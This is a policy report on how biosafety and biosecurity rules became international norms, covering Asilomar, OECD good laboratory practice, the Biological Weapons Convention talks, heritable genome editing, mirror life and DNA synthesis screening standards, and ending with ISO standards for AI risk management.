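In April 1990, the European Community passed special laws despite the OECD's policy advice, but borrowed technical wording from the OECD's voluntary text. The Community's directive on contained use gives nearly the same criteria as the OECD text for the lowest-risk group of organisms, and its directive on releases adopts the step-by-step principle.

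The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, adopted in January 2000 and in force since September 2003, requires exporters to obtain the importing country's consent before the first shipment of seeds or other living modified organisms meant for release into the environment. The treaty's annex on risk assessment repeats the case-by-case approach passed down from Asilomar. But its main obligation, the duty to obtain consent, came out of negotiations over trade, development and the environment, as did the importer's right to refuse when the science is uncertain. The United States and other large grain exporters resisted many of these provisions, and the United States never joined.

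The protocol still matters for newer technology. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Ad Hoc Technical Expert Group on Synthetic Biology* (2026) cites an earlier finding that organisms from current synthetic biology resemble those the protocol already covers. In October 2026, governments meeting in Yerevan adopted further decisions on synthetic biology and on assessing the risks of modified organisms, according to the Convention's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026).

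### What Asilomar left out

The organisers of Asilomar kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda. The treaty banning biological weapons came into force a month after the meeting. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar while their government was setting up a secret programme to engineer pathogens. Containment rules cannot restrain a government that wants a dangerous organism. The US government also focused on accidents for a long time and had no general policy on overseeing dual-use research until 2012.

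Other critics objected to the choice of participants, most of whom were scientists with a stake in the research going ahead. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that the scientists were making public policy in private, and a group of politically active scientists in Boston wanted laboratory workers and the public to have a say. In 2015 Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha argued that Asilomar had let scientists define which risks counted and then present their own solution as sufficient.

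Events in Cambridge, Massachusetts, suggest that wider participation would have been workable. In 1976 the city council halted the higher-risk experiments at Harvard and MIT and asked a board of residents, few of them scientists, to consider whether they should go ahead. After several months the board accepted the research with some extra safeguards.

Berg later defended the narrow agenda, saying that time was short and that the more distant uses of the technology were still speculative. The narrow agenda probably helped the participants agree in under four days. Settling weapons policy as well would have required diplomats and military officials, who could have prevented any agreement. But no comparable meeting on security followed, so leaving security out mattered more than the organisers seem to have expected.

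### Good laboratory practice

In the mid-1970s, inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found serious faults in the animal studies that companies submitted to show their products were safe. At Industrial Bio-Test, a large contract laboratory, staff had fabricated results. The FDA proposed rules on "good laboratory practice" in 1976 and finalized them in December 1978. The rules require each study to have a named director responsible for it, a written protocol, preserved records and checks by quality-assurance staff who do not work on the study.

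Chemical and drug companies now might have to repeat the same animal tests under different rules in every country. In 1978 an OECD expert group led by the United States took the FDA's text as its starting point. In May 1981 the OECD Council adopted a binding Decision on the mutual acceptance of data, with the OECD's principles of good laboratory practice attached. If a laboratory in one member country follows the principles and the OECD's test methods, regulators in the other member countries must accept its data.

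Regulators needed to trust foreign laboratories, so in 1989 the OECD Council required each government to inspect its own laboratories. Officials from other countries now evaluate these national inspection programmes. Non-members including India, Brazil and South Africa have joined the system, and the OECD estimated in 2019 that it saves governments and companies more than €300 million a year.

Good laboratory practice makes toxicity studies traceable, but regulators must still decide how much toxicity is acceptable, and a well-documented study can still be poorly designed. It was easier to internationalise than most safety rules because the companies that paid to comply also saved money by not repeating tests.

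### From a European workshop to ISO 35001

The rules for laboratories that handle pathogens developed differently, without the backing of a powerful agency. In 2008 the European standards committee CEN published *CWA 15793*, on managing "biorisk" in laboratories. Because it was a workshop agreement, the participants could approve it without a vote of national standards bodies. The participants came from 24 countries and included biosafety professionals from Europe and the United States.

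The agreement applied the methods of a management-system standard to biosafety and biosecurity together. It required a laboratory's senior managers to adopt a policy, assess risks, keep an inventory of dangerous material, check that staff were competent and reliable, investigate incidents and audit the results. CEN renewed the agreement in 2011 for a final three years.

ISO's committee on medical laboratories, TC 212, then used the workshop agreement as the basis for a full standard, *ISO 35001*, published in November 2019. ISO kept the term "biorisk" and the main elements of the system, but rearranged the elements to fit the common structure of its other management standards. The standard came more than eleven years after the workshop agreement, much longer than ISO's usual three years, but laboratories could use the earlier text in the meantime.

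ISO 35001 required little of governments. Countries that voted for it did not have to apply it, and laboratories that adopt it choose their own level of acceptable risk. The standard also does not list experiments that nobody should do. Its drafters succeeded in getting it published, but publication does not show that laboratories became safer.

### The verification protocol for the weapons ban

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without a system for checking whether states comply. Governments began negotiating one in January 1995, as a protocol to the convention, but had settled little by 1997. In one draft from that year (BWC Ad Hoc Group, 1997), square brackets mark disputed wording. They surround the sentence requiring each state to submit an initial declaration, the 60-day deadline for doing so, and even the word "verification".

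The chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, issued a compromise text of about 200 pages in March 2001. The text would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes and certain laboratories and production plants. It would also have created an international organisation to visit some of these sites and investigate suspected violations.

The United States rejected the proposed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention on 25 July 2001. Its negotiator argued that site visits would rarely detect cheating, because the same fermenters can make vaccines or weapons and a small site is easy to hide. He also said the visits would expose biodefence secrets and confidential business information. American drug companies were also worried about trade secrets. Supporters of the protocol, including the European Union, accepted that it could not prove compliance, but thought declarations and visits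 would make cheating harder and give states a way to clear up suspicions.

CBW Events, which publishes reports on the convention's meetings, notes that the United States implicitly rejected both the negotiators' older draft and the chairman's compromise. The group worked by consensus, so the other states could not proceed with either one. The talks ended without an agreed text, and governments did not put verification back on the agenda until 2022.

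### The weapons convention in late 2026

A review conference in December 2022 set up a working group on strengthening the convention and proposed two permanent mechanisms, one to review scientific developments and one to help countries cooperate on peaceful biology. The working group was still negotiating its report in August 2026, after more than 50 working days. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegations had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the draft text, either formally or in informal talks.

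That percentage makes agreement look closer than it is. Delegations accept each paragraph provisionally, and if they fail to adopt the whole report, no state has to stand by the paragraphs it accepted. On the first day of the August session, delegates reopened the first paragraph they had informally agreed. Iran and Russia had objected to parts of the report at earlier sessions. In August the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the section on verification and opposed letting the European Union and other donors that are not member states pay into a cooperation fund.

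If governments adopt the report, it would set up another group, open to all member states, to discuss a verification system, but it would not create one. Under a proposal in a United Nations transcript, the group would cover prohibited activities; agents and toxins, including their quantities; and equipment and means of delivery.

The working group's last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026. In a video message that day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that the convention still had no permanent scientific body and no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). The next two review conferences are due in 2027 and 2032.

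Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that some delegates had begun asking whether another forum would work better. One candidate is the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. It could cover investigations of alleged attacks, and it lacks the provisions on technology sharing that have divided members of the convention.

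### The Tianjin guidelines

The working group's draft has one sentence on the Tianjin guidelines, ten principles for scientists' codes of conduct. In 2016 China and Pakistan proposed that the convention's members develop a model code. Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, turned the proposal into the guidelines and published them in July 2021. The principles cover subjects such as obeying the law, considering misuse at each stage of a project, training, and care in publishing results, but they don't provide for inspectors or penalties.

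The convention's members have still not approved the guidelines. An earlier draft of the working group's report said members would "endorse" them, and a later one used "acknowledge". CBW Events reports that Iran preferred "take note", the United States proposed deleting the sentence, and China said it could not accept anything weaker than "acknowledge". American experts had helped write the guidelines, so the dispute is probably less about their content than about giving China credit for an international norm.

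Universities and academies can use the guidelines without approval under the convention, and the InterAcademy Partnership endorsed them in 2021. The main loss is that governments have no shared commitment to promote them. There is little public evidence on how many institutions have changed their codes because of the guidelines.

### Heritable genome editing

CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen point, made it practical to edit human embryos, and those edits can pass to the person's descendants. UN News (2015) reported that in October 2015 the International Bioethics Committee of UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, accepted editing for prevention, diagnosis or treatment, but only "without enacting modifications for descendants". The Center for Genetics and Society reports that the committee's draft called for a moratorium on heritable edits. The committee's advice does not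 bind UNESCO's members.

In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. A Chinese court later sent him to prison. In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists, including some of CRISPR's developers, called in *Nature* for an international moratorium of fixed length, after which each country would decide for itself. Opponents worried that a moratorium would be hard to define, enforce and eventually lift. Margaret Hamburg, who co-chaired the WHO's expert committee on human genome editing, said that a vague moratorium was not the answer.

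The committee published its recommendations in July 2021. It advised the WHO to build up an international registry of trials and to create a confidential way to report illegal or unsafe research. It did not propose a moratorium, and the World Health Assembly has not made a binding rule.

National laws went further than the international texts. In 2020, Françoise Baylis and colleagues examined policies in 106 countries and found that 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with possible exceptions, and that none expressly allowed it. The Council of Europe's 1997 convention on human rights and biomedicine, which binds about 30 states, also forbids heritable editing. The norm against it is therefore widespread, even though the campaign for a global moratorium failed. The norm is weakest in countries without a clear law, where a clinic could set up.

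### What separates the two groups

The table compares the six cases.

| Case | Who could impose the rule early on | Gain for those who complied | Could one country block it? | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | NIH, through its grants | Research could resume; later, products could reach the market | Yes, at the OECD | Review by the institution's own committee |
| Good laboratory practice | FDA, through product approval | One set of tests for many markets | Yes, at the OECD | By the laboratory's own government |
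| Laboratory biorisk | Nobody | A recognised way to show good management | No, at ISO | Optional audit |
| Verification protocol | Nobody | More confidence in other states | Yes | By an international organisation |
| Tianjin guidelines | Individual institutions | Little | Yes | None |
| Moratorium on heritable editing | National legislatures | Little | No, at the WHO | None proposed |

Some proposals did not become international norms even though their texts were ready. The Tianjin guidelines were finished before the working group first met, and negotiators of the verification protocol had a complete draft treaty.

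A forum without a veto offers only a limited advantage in getting rules adopted. Any OECD member could have blocked the 1981 Decision or the 1986 Recommendation, but none did. At the WHO, a majority could have passed a recommendation against heritable editing, but nobody brought one to a vote. The veto seems to matter most when no government has much to gain from agreement. The Tianjin guidelines place about as few demands on governments as ISO 35001 does, and they might well have passed in a body where one objection could not stop them.

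Good laboratory practice became an international norm even though it requires regular inspections. Companies accept them because they cannot sell a drug or pesticide without credible data. The inspectors also come from the company's own government. The protocol offered states no comparable benefit for admitting foreign inspectors to their biodefence laboratories.

Money and market access are the explanation that best fits which rules became international norms. The NIH could withhold grants and the FDA could refuse to consider a study, so American laboratories were already following these rules by the time the OECD adopted its own texts in 1981 and 1986. Other countries then had a working system to copy and, for chemicals and drugs, a strong commercial reason to copy it. The exception is ISO 35001, whose text spread without such pressure, probably because adopting it did not commit anyone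 to anything.

American support explains the pattern almost as well. The two rules with the greatest reach began in US agencies, and the US government opposed both the verification protocol and the reference to the Tianjin guidelines. But US support was not always necessary, since the Cartagena Protocol became law for most of the world despite American objections.

Six cases are too few to settle which explanation is right, especially as their subjects differ. Some rules deal with accidents, which embarrass everyone, while rules on weapons require rivals to trust each other. The selection also favours successful rules, which leave a document number, a list of adherents and often an official history. A laboratory rule that one country tried and dropped in the 1990s may have left no trace outside a ministry's files. Many failed rules may have had a rich funder and a ready text, and counting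 them would make those advantages look less decisive.

### Mirror life, an open case

Scientists' warnings about mirror life let us watch the process from the start. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, and all known life uses left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make some of these molecules in the opposite form. A mirror organism would consist entirely of such molecules. Nobody has made one, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) says it might become possible in 10 to 30 years.

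In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Immune systems, and the viruses and predators that keep bacteria in check, evolved to recognise ordinary molecules and might fail to stop mirror bacteria. Most antibiotics would not work against them either, according to the WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) reports that several scientists who once tried to create mirror bacteria now oppose creating them. Germany's central committee on biological safety independently reviewed the analysis and supported its main findings.

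International bodies have responded mostly with advice:

- UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.
- The WHO published its questions and answers in February 2026. They refer governments to the 2022 framework on dual-use research and contain no new rule.
- *Mirror Life*, a brief from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, calls for a dedicated global forum to define red lines.
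- At the weapons convention, mirror biology was the subject of a lunchtime side event in August 2026, organised by Panama, Peru and the Johns Hopkins centre, according to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. The programme named the proposed scientific mechanism as one possible way for the convention to follow the subject, but that mechanism does not exist yet.
- The biodiversity convention's expert group made artificial cells one of its five priority areas in May 2026 and then ran out of time to discuss them. The options for a new group in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* (2026), a draft decision from that August, included AI and nature conservation but not artificial cells.

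These bodies have noticed the warnings, but none of these steps binds a government or a laboratory. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace has convened an international working group to write policy recommendations, including some for multilateral bodies, which one of them could use as a first draft.

Research funders may act sooner. The Biologist reports that UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public funder, has added mirror biology to its guidance on research with a risk of misuse. This guidance is much weaker than the NIH's 1976 rules, but a funder could make it stricter by refusing grants. Few laboratories could attempt the work today, and nearly all of them would need a large budget, so a handful of funders could enforce a ban without an inspectorate.

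The cost to industry depends on what the rule prohibits. Mirror bacteria have few foreseeable uses, but mirror molecules could become longer-lasting drugs, and the WHO does not regard these molecules as a focus of concern. Some scientists want research to stop before anyone builds a mirror ribosome, which would make mirror proteins inside a cell. That limit would prevent mirror bacteria much more reliably than a ban on the finished bacteria, but it would also rule out a potentially cheap way to produce the drugs.

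## How did DNA synthesis screening move from company practice to ISO?

Companies that sell made-to-order DNA began checking orders for dangerous sequences in the 2000s, before any government asked them to. The US government published guidance on these checks in 2010, and ISO included them in a standard on the quality of synthetic DNA in March 2024. The ISO standard is voluntary and gives few details. A US policy of November 2026 puts stronger pressure on companies because it will require federally funded scientists to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders.

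### How a company screens an order

A laboratory that needs a gene can order it online. The customer sends the sequence as a string of letters, one for each chemical unit, or nucleotide, and the company makes the DNA and ships it. Some laboratories instead make DNA themselves with a benchtop synthesiser. In 2006, a US advisory board recommended that biosecurity policy concentrate on the step where a computer file becomes physical DNA (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*).

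The company's software compares the order with a database of sequences from known pathogens and toxins. Many programs also compare the protein that the DNA would produce. The software flags a close match as a possible *sequence of concern*, a stretch of DNA or RNA that could contribute to a pathogen's or toxin's ability to do harm. Many matches pose no danger. The anthrax bacterium, for example, shares many genes with relatives that are harmless to people, and a program that flagged every shared gene would delay a lot of ordinary research.

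Policies also set a minimum sequence length, below which companies do not have to check orders. The US guidance of 2010 used 200 nucleotides, and the 2023 revision lowered it to 50. A typical bacterial gene has about 1,000. A lower minimum covers more orders, but short sequences are also more likely to occur in harmless organisms, so staff have more false alarms to review.

The company also has to confirm who is ordering and whether they have a legitimate use for the material. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) suggests that suppliers with few resources start by checking for an institutional email address, an affiliation and a delivery address. For a riskier order, a company might verify a licence or contact the institution's biosafety officer. Software cannot decide whether a use is legitimate, and the criteria in official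 guidance are often open to interpretation. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* (Rose, Alexanian and colleagues, 2024) includes customer screening as one of its five categories of questions for policymakers.

When the software flags an order, a specialist looks at the match and may ask the customer to explain the work. The company fills the order or refuses it, and may report a suspicious request to the authorities. In June 2025 NIST, the US standards agency, ordered DNA containing small pieces of poxvirus genomes, which it uses to make reference materials for diagnostic tests. The supplier found smallpox virus sequence in the order and required NIST to complete a further customer check, according to NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*. NIST had a good reason for its order, as many vaccine and diagnostics laboratories do, and screening leaves the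 decision on such orders to a person rather than banning the sequences outright.

### From a company protocol to government guidance

In 2002 researchers made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that by the mid-2000s private developers had written screening software for gene-synthesis companies to use voluntarily. In 2006 the British newspaper The Guardian bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier that had not properly vetted the buyer.

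Screening orders for security risks could put careful companies at a commercial disadvantage, because checks cost money and can delay delivery, and a customer who dislikes them can go to a rival. In 2009 five companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and agreed on a common protocol that covered how close a match had to be, when to escalate a case and which records to keep. Mehta and Hopkins explain that common rules were meant to discourage customers from trying one supplier after another until they found one that did not screen. The protocol could do this only among IGSC members.

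The US health department followed in October 2010 with voluntary guidance on double-stranded DNA, the usual form for genes. It then left the text unchanged for 13 years while the market grew. In *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a US non-profit, complained of "holes yet to be filled".

The October 2023 revision extended the guidance to RNA and single-stranded DNA, and to more people. Customers, suppliers and resellers should verify that anyone who receives a sequence of concern is legitimate and keep records of each transfer, according to *Synthetic nucleic acid screening*, from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR). Makers of benchtop synthesizers should check who is buying them and identify sequences of concern before a machine makes them.

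Britain published similar guidance, also voluntary, in October 2024. Mehta and Hopkins attribute the spread of such policies partly to informal contacts between officials, and point out that China and India, both large markets, have none. The companies' own protocol spread further, including to China, where two major suppliers, BGI and Tsingke Biotech, belong to the IGSC and attest that they screen.

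| Date | Text | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | IGSC protocol | Companies that join the consortium |
| October 2010 | US guidance | Nobody |
| October 2023 | Revised US guidance | Nobody |
| March 2024 | ISO 20688-2 | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it |
| April 2024 | US framework | Federally funded researchers, when they buy DNA |
| October 2024 | UK guidance | Nobody |
| December 2025 | Proposed EU Biotech Act | Every supplier in the EU market, if adopted |
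| November 2026 | US national policy | Federally funded researchers and the suppliers that sell to them; full force in October 2027 |

### The US government attaches screening to its grants

The White House issued a framework on 29 April 2024 that turned the guidance into a condition of federal funding for the life sciences. Scientists with such funding could buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesis machines only from suppliers that followed the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Suppliers mostly attested to their own compliance.

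President Trump withdrew the executive order behind the framework in January 2025, which put its standing in doubt, and in May he ordered a replacement. The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline in that order. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit organisation, describes the policy in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

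Outside verification is the main change. NIST will write the screening standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and test the services that do the screening. To qualify, a supplier must:

- send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a service that NIST has verified;
- verify its customers;
- report flagged orders to the authorities;
- keep records for at least eight years.

A benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified service has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. The health department will maintain a public list of qualifying suppliers, according to *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from the compliance training company CITI Program. A recipient that commits a violation can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

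Like the NIH's 1976 guidelines on recombinant DNA, the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. NTI points out that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

The policy will still have some effect abroad, because a foreign supplier that wants federally funded customers will have to meet the US rules. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US buyers make 30–40 per cent of worldwide purchases of synthetic DNA. Federally funded customers make only some of those purchases, so the policy directly covers a smaller share of the world market.

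Many companies want a law that makes screening mandatory for everyone. Members of both US parties have introduced bills, and in June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening. Leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed it, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by FAI, a think tank that helped organise the letter. A law would remove the price advantage that manufacturers that don't screen have over those that do. Mehta and Hopkins warn that it could also favour large companies, which can afford to comply more easily than small ones.

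### What the ISO standard requires

ISO published ISO 20688-2 in March 2024, after a final vote that ran from December 2023 to February 2024. The standard has 29 pages and costs 159 Swiss francs, according to ISO (2024). Most of it concerns the purity, yield and accuracy of synthetic DNA, and its introduction lists better products and "fair trade" as the aims.

The standard's commercial purpose helps explain how ISO's biotechnology committee, whose scope does not mention misuse, came to write rules on biosecurity. Members only had to accept some security provisions in a standard that the industry wanted for other reasons, rather than agree to a separate project on security. NIST contributed to the text and reports that it worked to align the biosafety and biosecurity requirements with current best practice. It also chairs the group that advises on the US position in the committee, so it was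 well placed to bring American practice into the standard.

Clause 6, about a page long, covers biosafety and biosecurity, including a mechanism for screening DNA sequences. Other clauses also relate to security. The standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, as its introduction explains (ISO, 2024).

| The producer "shall" | The producer "should" |
|---|---|
| Document a process for assessing biosafety and biosecurity risks | Screen sequences against a list of pathogens and toxins |
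| Protect order and customer data from unauthorised access | Have a procedure to ensure that customers and end users of sequences of concern are legitimate |
| Take adequate cybersecurity measures | Tell customers when their order contains a sequence of concern |

The recommendations in the right-hand column come from the clause on biorisk management, which does not name the list of pathogens and toxins or explain what makes a customer legitimate. For ranking risks, it refers to an example in an annex. This vagueness may have made agreement easier, because governments control different organisms and a standard built on one country's list could have lost votes elsewhere.

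The standard's definition of a sequence of concern is also loose. It covers any sequence of 50 base pairs or more that encodes "biological functions", as well as any that directly causes or increases toxicity or the ability to cause disease. Read literally, the first part would include the gene for insulin. A company therefore needs other guidance, or its own experts, to decide what to flag. *Taking stock of the biosecurity landscape* (Peresson, 2025) describes the standard's treatment of screening as an "overview of expected screening but few details".

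ISO 20688-2 also covers only double-stranded DNA, although the US guidance had extended to RNA and single-stranded DNA five months before ISO published the standard. Another part of the series, from 2020, covers the production and quality of short strands.

Mehta and Hopkins argue that US purchasing rules give suppliers a reason to follow the ISO standard, because one certificate could then serve them in several countries. The new US policy weakens this argument because it requires suppliers to use a screening service that NIST has verified, so an ISO certificate will not be enough by itself.

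### IBBIS and a possible third part

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an independent organisation in Geneva, is trying to fill in the missing details. It offers free screening software, the Common Mechanism, developed with experts from Africa, Asia, Europe and North America. Zakaria and colleagues, who include Peresson of IBBIS, explain that the software is based in Switzerland so that it does not appear to belong to any one country's system.

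IBBIS began consulting on standards in January 2025 and launched the DNA Screening Standards Consortium that November. According to IBBIS, the consortium is developing recommendations to strengthen existing standards, and harmonised guidance for policymakers is to follow.

On 17 June 2026 ISO registered a preliminary item for a third part of its series, ISO 20688-3. Its purpose is to give companies a way to put clause 6 of the 2024 standard into practice, and to extend it to other kinds of synthetic DNA and RNA. The scope in ISO (2026) includes:

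- the minimum length for screening, and how to identify sequences of concern by what they do as well as by a list;
- checks on the customer and on the intended use;
- escalation, reporting and record-keeping;
- benchtop machines and outside screening services;
- cybersecurity and independent assurance.

The reference to function matters because AI tools can now design proteins that no list contains. But when NIST, Microsoft and the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience tested AI-generated versions of harmless proteins as stand-ins for dangerous ones, they found that a predicted structure similar to the original's did not guarantee that the protein kept its function. A standard that relied only on resemblance could therefore produce false alarms as well as misses.

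The scope also includes a disclaimer that the document "does not establish legal obligations, define binding control lists" or prescribe particular software. Governments with different lists could therefore all use it, but two companies could both follow the standard, screen against different lists and reach different decisions on the same order.

ISO has not settled whether part 3 will contain requirements or advice. The title uses the phrase "screening requirements", but the scope first describes "implementation guidance" and "recommended approaches", then states that the standard requires companies to screen DNA before making it. This affects how useful the standard will be, because an auditor can certify a company against requirements but not against suggestions.

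Suitable material for a first draft already exists. The IBBIS consortium is working on its recommendations, and NIST has completed a draft guide for suppliers. If the committee votes to start the project in early 2027, a full standard will probably appear around 2030. ISO's process for adopting finished texts would be much faster.

### How many suppliers screen?

Only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers (just under 10 per cent) have screening that can be identified from public information, according to IBBIS data cited by Zakaria and colleagues. EBRC reported in 2022 that the IGSC had suggested its members hold about 80 per cent of the world's capacity to make DNA. The two figures are compatible if a few large companies make most of the DNA. IBBIS's count also misses any company that screens without advertising it, and the 80 per cent figure is the industry's own estimate.

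The lower figure is more worrying for security because someone who wants to cause harm needs only one supplier, however small its market share. IBBIS also interviewed people in 15 African countries, where researchers reported that their suppliers did little or no screening. Zakaria and colleagues attribute such gaps mostly to cost and a lack of clear rules, rather than opposition to screening.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the funder Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. It also wants it to stay hard to tell which suppliers might let a dangerous order through. That aim conflicts with the usual practice of publishing who meets a standard, and the US government plans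 a public list.

### How well does the screening work?

NIST has run a monthly test since August 2025. NIST provides 1,000 sequences to three non-profit organisations, IBBIS, MITRE and SecureDNA. Suppliers get the set from these organisations, mark each sequence "flag" or "no flag", and return their answers for scoring. Suppliers should flag 200 of the sequences and should not flag another 200. The other 600 are ungraded.

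NIST reports two measures. *Sensitivity* is the share of dangerous sequences that a supplier flags. *Accuracy* is the share of all graded sequences, dangerous and harmless, that it labels correctly. Suppose a test has ten dangerous sequences and ten harmless ones, and a supplier flags nine of the dangerous ones and three of the harmless ones. Its sensitivity is 9/10, or 0.9. It labels 16 of the 20 sequences correctly, so its accuracy is 16/20, or 0.8. A supplier that flagged everything on this test would have a sensitivity of 1 but an accuracy of only 0.5.

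| | Pass mark | Median result, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | above 0.95 | 0.9675 |
| Accuracy | above 0.75 | 0.9788 |

A supplier with both median scores would miss six or seven of the 200 dangerous sequences and wrongly flag about two of the 200 harmless ones. A supplier that caught 191 of the dangerous sequences could wrongly flag 90 of the harmless ones and still meet the pass marks. It makes sense to be stricter about misses, since a false alarm mainly causes delay, and companies have commercial reasons to avoid delaying good customers.

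These are good results, but they come from suppliers that chose to take the test. NIST does not report how many did, and a company without screening software has nothing to submit. The test also covers only the sequence check, so a supplier could score well and still be careless about vetting its customers. NIST's benchmark for baseline screening uses sequences of 200 base pairs, but NIST is preparing a version with 50, the length in the ISO standard and the new US policy.

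NIST's poxvirus order gives some evidence about the rest of the process. After the first supplier flagged it, NIST sent the same order to others. Of twelve orders in all, nine led to some follow-up with NIST and three went through without any. NIST gives three possible reasons for those three:

- the supplier did not screen for sequences of concern;
- its screening judged the sequences safe;
- its screening flagged them, but the supplier recognised NIST as a legitimate customer.

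The system worked as intended in the last case, so the three orders should not all count as failures. NIST does not break them down by reason. A well-known government laboratory is also an easy customer to approve, so the exercise provides little evidence of how suppliers would treat an unfamiliar buyer.

### The proposed EU Biotech Act

In 2024, no country legally required companies to screen DNA orders, according to *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. On 16 December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require screening in the EU. Most of the act concerns the competitiveness of health biotechnology. Preventing misuse is one of its seven specific objectives, according to the European Parliament's summary of the proposal, *European Biotech Act*.

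The Act would apply to every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU, whoever pays for the order, which would close the gap that the US policy leaves for private buyers. Suppliers would have to screen orders and report suspicious transactions, and benchtop machines would need built-in screening. National authorities would audit suppliers according to risk. Mehta and Hopkins report penalties of up to 5 per cent of a company's annual worldwide revenue.

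Neither the Parliament's summary nor the accounts by Mehta and Hopkins and by Zakaria and colleagues describe the ISO standard as a way to comply with the Act. The two could be linked later if the Commission requested a harmonised standard and the European standards bodies started from ISO's text. Trade law might also give the EU a reason to use the ISO standard, since synthetic DNA is a physical product. But a duty to vet customers is not obviously a rule about a product, and the EU could argue that the 2024 standard is too vague to be effective.

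The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, both have to approve the Act. The Commission also planned a second act, on industrial biotechnology (Amand-Eeckhout, *European biotech act*, 2026). In October 2026, Mehta and Hopkins still listed the first act as under consideration, with adoption expected in 2027. Including screening in a larger bill can delay it. New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill would make screening compulsory, but it has stalled because of a dispute over its provisions on genetically modified organisms.

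If the EU keeps to its timetable, it will have a binding law about three years before ISO is likely to finish part 3 by the ordinary route. The committee would be writing for companies that already had to follow European and American rules, and would have much less freedom to set its own minimum length, reporting procedure or definition of a sequence of concern.

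## What do AI standards require, and do they cover catastrophic risks?

ISO's published AI standards mainly set out how an organisation should manage risk, but do not limit how much risk it may accept. A developer can be certified under the best known of them, ISO/IEC 42001, even if nobody outside the company has tested whether its model could help someone make a weapon. The EU's code of practice for the most capable models covers catastrophic risks much more directly, but it is not a standard, and each company that signs it sets its own limits on acceptable risk.

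### What the ISO standards contain

ISO/IEC 22989, published in 2022, is a vocabulary that gives committees, companies and regulators common meanings for terms such as "AI system" and "robustness". One entry that matters for safety is "controllability", the ability of a person or other outside agent to intervene in how a system works. The standard does not require any system to have this property.

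ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, adapts ISO 31000, ISO's general guide to risk management, to AI. It recommends that an organisation identify its risks, estimate how likely and serious each one is, compare them with limits the organisation has chosen, reduce those that exceed the limits, and keep checking. Because the text contains only recommendations, organisations cannot be certified against it.

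ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, turns similar steps into requirements. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, an organisation must assess the impact of its AI, define which risks it will accept, make specific people responsible, and monitor the results. *ISO 42001* (Gierl, 2026) explains that an annex contains 38 controls. The organisation must state in writing which it applies and justify leaving out the rest.

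*Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) classifies ISO/IEC 42001 as a process standard, which prescribes procedures rather than an outcome such as a minimum level of safety. ISO and IEC have also published more technical reports on robustness and bias, but Schiff notes that these often lack precise thresholds.

### Certifying a chatbot company

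Suppose some business customers of a chatbot company ask it for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. ISO does not issue certificates, so the company hires a certification body. Since 2025 these bodies have had their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which covers matters such as choosing the audit team and calculating audit length, according to the online catalogue iTeh Standards.

The company first decides what the certificate will cover. It could include the chatbot and leave out the experimental models in its laboratory. It must also define its role, for example whether it develops the AI or only uses another company's.

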